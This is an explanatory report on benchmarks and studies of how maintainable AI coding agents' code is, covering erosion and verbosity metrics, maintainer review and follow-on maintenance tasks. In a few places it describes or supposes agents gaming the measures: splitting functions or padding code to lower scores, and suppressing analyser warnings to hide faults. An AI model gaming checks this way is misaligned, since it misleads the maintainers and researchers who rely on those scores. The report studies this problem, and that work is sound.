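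In one task, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning a program prints. Here are two ways to print a two-line warning, in simplified form.

```cpp
// Passes the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Fails the blocker
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr     << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so no test of the program's present behaviour could distinguish them. If somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the second version will send half of the warning to the file and the other half to the screen. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently chose the second version.

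The developers also looked for faults in their own criteria. Each task's writer tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. Each writer also had to write four solutions of differing quality and check that the scores reflected those differences. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) than on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that relies on tests.

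### The latest scores

In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Version 1.1 added a rule against looking up solutions online. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run scores zero if the graders flag it for unfair use of the internet.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and its tasks have 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the task describes a bug that also exists in a similar part of the program, the agent should fix it in both places without being asked. The table gives each model's score on the two versions and the difference.

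| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% when Anthropic released it on 9 November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at very high effort. Running Fable at maximum effort raised its average cost to $44.70 per task and lowered its score. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, so 49.1% may no longer be the best result. OpenAI says the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol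 came within 0.5 points of Astra at about a fifth of the cost (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*).

Cognition has a commercial interest in these rankings. It promoted its own model in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) with a FrontierCode score of 50.0%, third among the eight models in the table. On version 2.0 of the benchmark, SWE-2 fell to sixth. Cognition published this result even though it was bad for its own product, which is mildly reassuring about the grading. The fall also shows how much a model's apparent ability to write mergeable code can depend on the graders' choice of tasks and criteria.

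FrontierCode's overall score also does not separate messy code from broken code, because a zero can mean either that the program did not work or that it worked but failed a blocker about design. Anyone using it to study maintainability needs the results for each criterion to count the patches that passed every behavioural test but failed on quality.

### Whose taste?

The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that asking whether a maintainer would merge a patch "drags subjectivity in with it". METR's human baseline supports this objection, because reviewers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

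As a partial check on how much of its gap comes from fussiness, METR counted a patch as a success if the reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, even if the reviewer had requested changes. This looser standard reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 points to 23.8. Objections to nearly ready patches therefore account for some of the gap, but most of it remains.

The differences between projects are harder to interpret. The gap was 43.1 points in pytest and 18.3 in scikit-learn, but pytest had only one reviewer, who may simply have been strict. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between its two maintainers, so the study does not measure how often maintainers of the same project disagree. Anyone repeating it should have two people independently review at least some of the patches.

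FrontierCode applies the same criteria to every model, which makes the grade repeatable, but the grade still depends on the taste of whoever wrote the criteria. In the `LOG_WARNING` task, for example, Opus 4.8's patch could have earned most of the points instead of none if the task's author had classed the mixed version as a minor flaw. The benchmark can also be stricter than projects are in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits kept finding overlooked cases in the merged code. A patch with a low score may therefore be one that a busy maintainer would have accepted.

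### What the rejections cannot show about pressure

METR's study cannot show that agents write worse code because only a score counts, since it has no comparison group of agents that expected a maintainer to review their patches. The agents in the study do appear to have worked only for a score. Epoch AI ran them to obtain benchmark scores and METR arranged the reviews afterwards, so their instructions are unlikely to have said that a maintainer would judge the result. Their code also had the faults we would expect if the claim were true.

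METR says that its results don't reveal a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better prompting would probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. If so, this would support the idea that agents write better code when told that quality matters. But METR did not test this, and its study covers only one benchmark and one agent set-up.

The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments. In live projects, an agent can revise its pull request after review until the maintainer is satisfied. Letting METR's agents do the same would surely have raised the acceptance rate, but the increase would have shown only that they can follow corrections. To find out whether agents write more carefully when they expect review, researchers have to compare first drafts.

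FrontierCode comes a little closer to the reviewed condition because its agents receive the project's guidelines on testing and style. Models still fail many of its tasks, so written guidelines don't guarantee mergeable code. They may help, but testing that would require running the same model on the same tasks without the guidelines and comparing the code quality scores. Comparing different models on the published leaderboard wouldn't answer the question because, as Epoch AI notes, they run in different agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, which can add their own instructions.

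With a small change, METR's procedure could test the claim. A researcher would give one model the same issues under two prompts, one saying that hidden tests alone will decide the score and the other saying that a maintainer will decide whether to merge the patch. Maintainers would then review the first drafts without knowing which prompt produced them. The human baseline matters less in this design, because dividing both acceptance rates by 68% doesn't change their ratio.

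The comparison should include only issues on which both drafts passed the tests. Otherwise, if one prompt led the agent to solve only the easier issues, its patches might look cleaner just because they were simpler. The study would also need more patches than METR had for each model. With 60 passing patches per prompt and an acceptance rate near 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points, so the study could easily miss a 10-point improvement. Several attempts at each issue would narrow the margin but take more of the maintainers' time.

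## Measuring the structure of the code

Unlike a maintainer, a program can measure thousands of patches quickly and apply the same rule to each. But it can count only what someone has defined precisely, such as branches in a function or duplicated lines. These counts are rough signs of maintainability, and an agent can improve some of them without making the code easier to change.

### Complexity and erosion

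Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate it, by counting the branches and adding one. A branch is any point where the code can go one of two ways, such as an `if`, a loop, an `and` or an `or`. The parcel-pricing function with five `if` lines therefore has a complexity of 6, while the one that looks prices up in a table has a complexity of 1.

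Functions with many paths tend to be hard to follow and need many tests. Total complexity reveals little about how well somebody organised a program, however, because any large program has many branches. Orlanski and colleagues observed that agents tend to patch new logic into existing functions, so they devised a measure of how much complexity has piled up in the most complex ones. They call it structural erosion. Each function gets a weight:

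weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total weight of the functions with complexity above 10, divided by the total weight of all functions. It ranges from 0 to 1. A function's weight grows with the square root of its length, so a function that is four times as long weighs only twice as much.

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
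| B | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| C | 12 | 49 | 12 × 7 = 84 |
| Total | | | 130 |

Only function C is above the limit, so erosion is 84 ÷ 130, or about 0.65.

Some published erosion scores are calculated differently. Chapados and colleagues use the same weights and limit but exclude test code, whereas SlopCodeBench includes every function in the code base. In an earlier blog post, Orlanski took the percentage of functions with complexity above 10, counting those above 30 twice, and added the number of style-checker errors per line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.442 on that version and about 0.75 on the current one, which also covers more problems. Orlanski's tool for scoring any code base, *scb-check*, reports the current measure and a variant based on cognitive complexity, which penalises nested code more heavily.

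### Splitting functions to lower the score

Suppose an agent moves five of function C's 11 branches into a new function. The two functions then have complexities of 7 and 6, both below the limit, and erosion falls from 0.65 to zero. The program still has 19 branches, so its logic is no simpler. Erosion is zero whether or not the split helps the next programmer. It may help if each half does a clear job under a good name. If the agent cut the function at an arbitrary point, the programmer now has to read two functions to understand one task.

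Chapados and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. After each turn in which an agent changed code, they sent it a list of the changed functions with complexity above 6. These agents' code had much lower erosion than code from agents given only general advice about readability. To undo most of the splitting, the researchers then merged each function with a single caller into that caller and recalculated erosion. For GPT-6 Luna on SlopCodeBench's problems, the list had lowered erosion by 0.692, but only 0.063 of that drop remained after the recalculation. Luna's programs also had 14% fewer branches, so some of the simplification was real. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rebuilt Python libraries from their specifications, the list lowered erosion by 0.134, but the number of branches rose by 1%.

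The recalculation is harsh because it also undoes sensible functions, including some written by the libraries' original authors. When the researchers read the 20 largest reductions from two of the models, they judged that 17 had divided the code into named, testable concepts. Lower erosion can therefore reflect a real improvement even when the branch count stays the same, but confirming this requires reading the code.

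### Verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues define verbosity as the share of lines that either match a known wasteful pattern or duplicate the structure of other code. They find the patterns with ast-grep, a tool that searches code by its syntax. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the page that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, lists some of the rules. One catches `json.loads(json.dumps(x))`, which copies data by converting it to text and back. Another catches loops that step through the positions in a list when they could step through the items.

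A line counts only once, even if it breaks two rules, or breaks one and is also a copy. If a 100-line program has 20 wasteful lines and 15 copied lines, and 5 of these lines are both, its verbosity is 0.30.

Verbosity and erosion measure different faults, so a program can score high on one and low on the other. A program can repeat the same simple function twenty times and have no erosion. One with no repetition can still have high erosion if a single tangled function holds nearly all its complexity.

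### Programs that agents keep extending

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent has to choose a design itself and build on it at later checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, all writing Python. The standard prompt asks for a program that "100% solves the specification" and tells the agent that this is all it needs to do. The prompt mentions neither a score nor a reviewer, but it is closer to the score-only side of the claim.

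Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 built a command-line tool for managing resources. The tool's `main()` function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The function's weight in the erosion formula increased about eighteenfold.

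At the first checkpoint, `main()` used Python's standard library to read the user's command-line options. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced this with its own loop, which had two branches for each of seven options, for example one for `--role admin` and another for `--role=admin`. The branches all followed the same template, but the agent never moved them into a shared function.

Copying also explains most of the rise in verbosity. Across all attempts, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%, so the agents wrote individual lines about as well at the end as at the start.

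No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints. To solve a checkpoint, the code must pass every test for that checkpoint and all the earlier ones, so one early mistake can make all the later checkpoints fail. GPT-5.5 solved 28.1% of checkpoints when only the current checkpoint's tests counted. Agents passed a much higher share of individual tests. In Chapados and colleagues' runs with four other models, agents given only general advice passed between 67% and 78% of the tests at the final checkpoint.

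The erosion results are limited evidence about the claim because the solve rate was low. Most of the programs had at least one functional fault, so they are not clear examples of messy code that works. Anyone reusing the benchmark to test this claim should report erosion and verbosity separately for the checkpoints that passed every test.

### The comparison with human code

Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks.

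| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

Agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and twice as eroded as the code in human repositories. Only 18 of the 473 human repositories were more verbose than the agents' average. Some of the later human commits may contain AI-written code, but this barely affects the comparison, since the median verbosity of the human code was 0.155 before ChatGPT's release and 0.166 after it.

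The difference in levels is convincing, but the difference in speed is harder to interpret. A step for an agent is a checkpoint that adds several features to a small program, while a step for a human repository is the gap between two commits in a random sample of up to 30, neither of which necessarily changed much of a large code base. The human projects were also ones that people had kept maintaining, which presumably excludes many badly organised projects. A fairer test would have human programmers work through the same 36 problems.

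Respected projects can also score badly. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each family of models and these files repeat a lot of code. SciPy, a scientific library, has an erosion of 0.441, compared with 0.209 for the web framework Flask. Numerical algorithms may need more branches than a web framework does, so SciPy is not necessarily half as maintainable as Flask.

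### Newer models

Snorkel AI's leaderboard has results for more recent models. The table shows a selection as of 21 November 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Model | Effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.559 | 0.158 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 15.3% | 0.789 | 0.391 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.701 | 0.229 |
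| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.494 | 0.319 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 0.658 | 0.376 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.700 | 0.347 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.467 | 0.240 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.495 | 0.240 |

The best solve rate has risen by only three checkpoints, from 29 of 196 to 32. Verbosity has improved more, and GPT-6 Astra's best score, 0.158, is below the average for human repositories. Every model in the table, including GPT-6 Astra, still has erosion well above the human average. The newest agents seem to have improved more at avoiding repetition than at spreading complexity across functions.

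The scores also vary a good deal within a single model. Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.700 at medium effort and 0.495 at extra-high effort, a bigger gap than between many pairs of models. A researcher who ran the reviewed tasks at one effort setting and the scored tasks at another could easily mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of how the code was judged.

Effort may not be the whole explanation, because the prompt may also matter and the leaderboard doesn't list it. GPT-5.4 appears three times at high effort, with erosion of 0.280, 0.394 and 0.509. These figures match Orlanski and colleagues' runs with, respectively, a prompt against sloppy code, a prompt to plan first and the standard prompt. The lowest figure is therefore a poor guide to the model's normal behaviour.

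Verbosity scores have also changed between versions of the leaderboard. An earlier copy of Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* gives GPT-5.5 a verbosity of 0.269, while the later version gives 0.319. Both scores appear to come from the same run, because the erosion, cost and software version are identical. Researchers should save the code and rescore all of it with one version of the tool.

### Checking for a particular design

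Erosion and verbosity can be measured in any program, so they cannot show whether a change suits its project. *Needle in the Repo*, the March 2026 benchmark in which 17 of 23 set-ups copied the `add` function for each type of number, tests this directly. Each of its 21 small C++ tasks has hidden functional tests and a hidden script that checks the code for one design requirement.

In one task, the project already has shared functions that interpret and validate requests to filter records. The agent has to support a shorter filter syntax, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution converts the new syntax into the existing one and passes the result to the shared functions. The tempting shortcut is to write separate validation code, which programmers would then have to keep consistent with the original.

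The script looks for signs of the shortcut by searching for functions that convert text to numbers, and for the project's field names and error messages repeated outside the files meant for validation. No setup passed this task.

Zhu and colleagues tested each script on good solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses, and revised it until it separated them reliably. But a script that searches for particular text can still reject a sound design that its author did not foresee. In another task, the agent has to create a narrow interface for sorting, and the script looks for names that fit the project's conventions, such as `SortView`. An agent that built the right interface under an unusual name might fail.

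The table gives the share of attempts that passed both the functional tests and the structural check.

| Kind of requirement | What the agent should do | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Give changing data one clear owner | 58.7% |
| Change locality | Keep a small change in one place | 47.8% |
| Side-effect isolation | Keep logging and similar actions out of the core logic | 47.8% |
| Testability | Avoid hidden use of the clock or random numbers | 44.9% |
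| Extension structure | Add behaviour without piling up special cases | 41.3% |
| Reuse | Use what the project already provides | 31.9% |
| Interfaces | Keep interfaces narrow and their implementations interchangeable | 26.1% |
| Division of responsibilities | Keep separate jobs in separate components | 15.2% |
| Dependency control | Let each module rely only on what it needs | 4.3% |

Each kind of requirement has only two or three tasks, so these percentages depend as much on the tasks as on the requirements. For reuse, 22 of the 23 set-ups passed one task and none passed the other two. Code can also score low because it does not work. The agents could read the project but could not compile or run anything, and 8.7% of all results failed to build. An agent working normally would have noticed and fixed many of these errors.

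The 64 results that passed every functional test but failed the structural check are better evidence of messy code that works, but 48 of them came from three tasks. That count is from the paper's text; one of its tables gives lower counts, which do not add up to 64. The debatable `add` task, one of the three, produced 17 of these results, and leaving it out lowers the rate from 13.3% to 10.2%.

Another of the three is easier to defend. The agent has to write a function that passes a packet of data from one module to the next, and the receiving module is supposed to validate the data. Fifteen set-ups produced working code in which the passing function also did some of the validation. A programmer who later changed the validation rules would have to discover that they were in two places.

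### How length, language and project size distort the scores

Adding unnecessary code can improve a score. The 100-line program has a verbosity of 0.30. If the agent adds 50 pointless lines that match none of the rules, verbosity falls to 0.20, although there is more to read. Branches per thousand lines has the same weakness. Unnecessary code doesn't lower the total number of branches, but that total rises whenever an agent builds more features. Chapados and colleagues found that a few runs raised the average branch count for some models because they completed much more of a library than their counterparts.

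*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve AI-written code, warns that length also biases language models used as judges, so asking one to rate readability doesn't remove the problem.

The programming language affects both what the tools measure and what the results mean. *scb-check* can read seven languages, but its rules for wasteful patterns work only on Python. In the other six, only copied lines count towards verbosity, so a TypeScript program can score lower than an equally wordy Python one. Design checks do not always carry over between languages either. The `add` task makes sense in C++, where a programmer must choose between a template and separate functions, but in Python one ordinary function already handles every type of number.

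In a very small program, erosion can jump from one extreme to the other. If the pricing function with five `if` lines is the whole program, its complexity is 6 and erosion is 0. If the firm adds five more types of parcel in the same style, complexity rises to 11 and erosion to 1, although the function is hardly more difficult to understand.

Large projects have the opposite problem. When Chapados and colleagues had agents update existing projects, erosion in the starting code averaged 0.330. The list of complex functions lowered it by only about 0.004, compared with 0.246 on SlopCodeBench, where agents had written all the code. Most of the code in an established project is there before the agent starts, so even a very bad patch barely changes the overall score. Researchers should measure the functions that the agent changed as well as the whole project.

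### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the suspected fault.

| Question | Measure | What to check as well |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent piling logic into a few functions? | Erosion | Whether the difference survives undoing the function splitting |
| Is the logic simpler overall? | Total number of branches | Whether both programs have the same features |
| Is the agent copying code? | Share of duplicated lines | Whether the project repeats code on purpose |
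| Is the agent padding its code? | Total lines, alongside verbosity | Whether the extra lines handle cases that the shorter version misses |
| Did the change fit the project's design? | A structural check written for the task | Whether unusual but sound designs pass |
| Does the code get worse as it grows? | Change in erosion and verbosity over successive tasks | Whether each step adds a similar amount of work |

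None of these measures is a forecast of how much trouble the next change will cause. In SlopCodeBench, line count correlated more strongly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.50) than erosion did (0.17).

Measures can also contradict each other. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two software architectures on eleven structural metrics, and SlopCodeBench's erosion measure gave the opposite result to the main findings. Researchers who calculate a dozen metrics and then choose which to report can pick the ones that favor a particular conclusion, so they should name their main metric before they see the data.

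Researchers can use these measures alongside maintainer review in the two-prompt experiment, provided they keep the effort setting and tools the same. Calculating the difference between the two programs within each task removes most of the distortion from language and project size, because both have the same starting point.

The agent should not know which structural measure the researcher will use, since it could then split functions or pad its code to score better. *scb-check* lets programmers suppress many of its warnings with a comment in the code. This is useful for deliberate exceptions, but an agent that knew about the tool could do the same to hide some faults. The `--include-all` option shows the suppressed warnings again, but it also scans files that Git is set to ignore, so researchers need to exclude any installed libraries by name to avoid scoring other people's code.

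## Testing whether later changes become harder

Structural measures only weakly predict how hard the next change will be, so a more direct test is to have someone make that change and see whether they succeed. However, one failed attempt is little evidence of a problem with the code, because some changes are hard no matter who wrote it.

A paired design deals with this problem. The researcher prepares two versions of a program, one with human-written code and one with an agent's code. The same agent then attempts the same task on both versions, with the same instructions, limits and tests. Only the inherited code differs, so a consistent difference in success must come from that code.

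The difference needs to be consistent because agents' results vary from run to run. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, one agent solved 43 of 100 tasks in one set of runs and 50 in another, although both sets started from identical code. Studies using the paired design should include a comparison like this to show how much of the difference could be due to chance.

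A test of the claim about reviewers and scores should use the same agent to write both versions, as in the two-prompt experiment. The studies published so far compare agents' code with people's, or clean code with messy code. They can show how much the inherited code matters, but not whether an agent writes differently depending on how its code will be judged.

### An agent's code against the original

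*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, released in June 2026, introduces a method called CodeThread for building such pairs from existing benchmarks:

1. Take a real issue, together with the project's code from just before people fixed it.
2. Delete the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving their names and inputs.
3. Have an agent rewrite the bodies from a description. The original code serves as the human version.
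4. Keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests that the original passed and still fails the tests for the issue. Otherwise it is either broken or has already done the next task.
5. Have the same agent fix the issue on each version, and run the benchmark's tests.

The researchers used 1,377 issues from four benchmarks. The table shows how the share of issues solved changed, in percentage points, when the agent worked on agent-written code instead of human-written code.

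| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Success fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons. GLM 4.7 had the largest drop, from 45.2% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The FeatBench row is the least reliable because it covers only 16 issues, so Claude's gain is one issue and GPT-5's loss is two. Across all the runs, including those on issues that not every model could use, success fell by about 5 percentage points.

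In 454 cases, the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64.3% of those cases, it succeeded on the human version. If the inherited code made no difference, the split should have been close to even.

The researchers then looked for features that distinguished cases where human code won from those where agent code won. Four standard metrics of the inherited code, including cyclomatic complexity and the number of lines, did not predict the winner and so did not explain the drop. But the estimates were too imprecise to prove that complexity is harmless. A one-unit increase in cyclomatic complexity could plausibly multiply the odds of a human win by anything from 0.53 to 1.61.

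Changes in how the code handled bad input or errors were a better predictor. When the agent's version differed from the original in this way, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high.

```python
# Original
def price(kind):
    return BASE[kind] * FUEL

# Rewritten
def price(kind):
    return BASE.get(kind, 0) * FUEL
```

Both functions give the right price for all five types of parcel, and both have a complexity of 1. For an unknown type, the original raises an error but the rewritten version returns a price of zero. If the next task is to show customers a message when the type is unknown, an agent might reasonably write code that catches the error, which the rewritten function never raises. No structural metric would flag this function, and many reviewers would miss the problem.

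It is less clear how often such differences cause the later failure. The researchers used a language model to examine 262 cases in which the agent's version behaved differently from the original and only the human version led to success. The model linked the failing test to the changed behaviour in 54 of them (20.6%) and found no connection in 195. Many of those 195 failures may be due to chance. Only the agent's version led to success in about 162 cases, and chance would be expected to produce a similar number in which only the human version did.

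### Following an agent through three tasks

CodeThread discards any agent-written version that fails the existing tests, a safeguard that real projects don't always have. SWE-Maintain, the October 2026 benchmark behind the 43-and-50 comparison, leaves the agent's mistakes in place. It has 100 sequences of three tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent starts every task from the developers' code in one condition, and from the code it left after the previous task in the other. The agent has no memory of its earlier work and never sees the tests.

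The researchers ran each of five coding systems with GPT-5.6 Luna and with DeepSeek V4 Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of attempts at a second or third task. Agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code, and it was lower for all ten combinations of system and model. The gap was 4.0 points at the second task and 7.2 at the third. On the first task, where both conditions started from identical code, the solve rate was 1.8 points higher in the condition where agents went on to build on their own code.

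The margin of error on the 5.6-point drop was about 1.6 points. Testing a single agent on 200 later tasks would give a margin of roughly 5 points, so a drop of this size could easily be missed.

The researchers also applied a stricter standard, which also required the tests for all earlier tasks to pass. The success rate fell from 33.6% on the developers' code to 19.6% on the agents' own, a drop of 14.0 points. This larger drop reflects the state a maintainer would find the project in, but it exaggerates how much harder the next change became, because an agent that inherits a failing test must repair a fault nobody has told it about to meet the standard.

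To find the source of the drop, the researchers separated the attempts by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. The last two columns give the change in success, in points, compared with starting from the developers' code.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
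| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* concludes that agents' changes hinder later work mainly by leaving test failures behind, rather than by making the code harder to maintain. The researchers reason that if messy code were the problem, agents would still do worse on code that agents had modified when that code passes its tests. Agents did not do measurably worse, even after the researchers excluded the few tasks that earlier changes had already solved.

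In one of the study's examples, a fault in short, readable code carried over into the next task. Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, had to add a function that reads a set of changes from a string. Its version, `return cls(diff.splitlines())`, drops the line endings, and it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the program accept strings. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty approach and failed again.

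"Inherited test failures" covers more than faulty code. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the next attempt started without a feature the project was supposed to have. In another 26%, a name used in the tests was missing from the code or a function took the wrong inputs, and some of those failures may reflect the developers' choice of names. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and the drop on the new task in these cases was 4.4 points. Wrong behaviour therefore makes later work harder even when names match.

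### Does code that passes its tests really cost nothing?

The split is good evidence that broken behaviour accounts for most of the loss, but weaker evidence that messiness does no harm. The researchers say they can rule out a disadvantage larger than half a point for code that passes its tests, but that applies to the stricter standard. For solving the new task alone, their estimate after removing the tasks already solved is a drop of 1.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.8-point drop to a 1.6-point gain. These data are compatible with a 3-point drop, which would be more than half of the overall drop.

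Restricting the analysis to code that passes also selects easier sequences. When agents started from the developers' code, they met the stricter standard on 54.3% of tasks in the passing group and 23.7% in the failing group. Comparing the two versions within each group is still fair because the tasks are the same. But we can't learn from the passing group how messy code affects harder tasks, where confusion is more likely to make an agent fail.

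Another problem is that messy code can itself cause test failures. Suppose an agent's first change is tangled but passes its tests. On the second task, the agent misreads that code and breaks something. The project then enters the third task already failing an earlier test, so any further trouble is attributed to the inherited failure, even though the tangled code led to it. The second task avoids this problem because only one agent-written change precedes it. Reporting second-task results separately, for projects whose first change passed its tests, would be a cleaner test than pooling them with third-task results.

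Passing the tests doesn't mean a change is complete either. The undefined-name error in the weekday-range task came from code that had passed the tests for two tasks in a row. To make the program run on Python 3, the developers had defined a set of names for the whole file. The agent had instead edited only the lines the tests exercised. Code the project added later relied on the shared names, which the agent's version lacked. A maintainer could call the agent's change messy, because it scattered a fix that belonged in one place, or unfinished, because the rest of the file still needed fixing.

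The researchers also compared six properties of the agents' earlier changes, such as size and complexity, and none predicted when passing code would hinder the next task. With only 36 such cases, they could have missed a sizeable effect. Complexity may still matter, because the 53 cases in which only the agent's code led to success were more common when the agent's change was simpler relative to the developers' own.

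The strongest reason for doubt comes from CodeThread, where success still fell by about 5 points after its filter removed every version that failed the existing tests. This may be partly because CodeThread's later fixes concern functions that the agent has just rewritten, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain don't depend on earlier changes. CodeThread's tests may also have missed differences in error handling that SWE-Maintain's would have caught. If so, both studies indicate that altered behaviour causes much of the difficulty with later changes, and they differ mainly in how much of that behaviour their tests detect.

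Both studies probably favour human code to some extent, because the later tasks grew out of the developers' own versions and the models may have seen those versions in training. This would make agents' code look worse than it is, so it could account for part of CodeThread's drop but cannot explain why SWE-Maintain found so little disadvantage once the code passed its tests.

### Clean and messy versions of one program

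Human code and agent code differ in behaviour as well as style. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (May 2026), Trivedi and Schmitt tried to change only the style. They work for SonarSource, whose product SonarQube searches code for faults such as duplicated logic and overly complex functions. Their study used six pairs of Java and Python projects. For three pairs, agents made a clean project messier by adding faults from a list of SonarQube's rules. For the other three, agents cleaned up a project that already had many such faults. The two versions in each pair passed the same tests, or lightly adapted ones.

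Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, or 660 trials in total. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones, so cleaner code did not improve its pass rate. But on clean code it read 7.1% fewer tokens and wrote 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, which Trivedi and Schmitt interpret as a sign of less uncertainty about its changes.

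These averages hide large differences between tasks. Excluding six simple control tasks, the agent read fewer tokens on the clean version in 16 of 27 tasks and more in the other 11. One task involved a program that used two blocks of code, each several hundred lines long, to decide how to handle each instruction. The clean version divided each block into about ten named functions. The agent could search for the function it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another task, the clean-up had added small functions around the central logic without simplifying it, and the agent read 8% more. *You don't need to make code spotless for AI* (2026), a blog post about the study, advises making code navigable rather than spotless, which fits both cases.

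The pass rates don't show whether the agent broke anything else in the project, because Trivedi and Schmitt ran only the hidden tests for each new task. An agent working on messy code might have added the new feature but damaged an older one, and the trial would still have counted as a full success. This omission is serious because the loss in SWE-Maintain more than doubled once earlier tests counted. The tasks may also have been too easy. More than 90% of tests passed on both versions, which left little room for clean code to raise the rate.

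There is some evidence that messy code leads to more breakage. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Borg and others in which AI tools broke code more often when they reorganised files with low CodeHealth. The company CodeScene calculates this score, which runs from 1 to 10, by deducting points for structural faults. Borg works for CodeScene, so both companies behind this research sell tools for measuring code quality.

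Their own study supports the finding about effort. Three language models reviewed and repaired 465 agent-written pull requests, and used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point of CodeHealth. A typical healthy pull request in the sample scored 6.9 points more than a typical unhealthy one, which implies roughly 22% to 35% fewer tokens. But the link disappeared when the researchers, who think unhealthy files take more tokens because they are longer, adjusted for file size. If they are right, tidying a file without shortening it may save few tokens.

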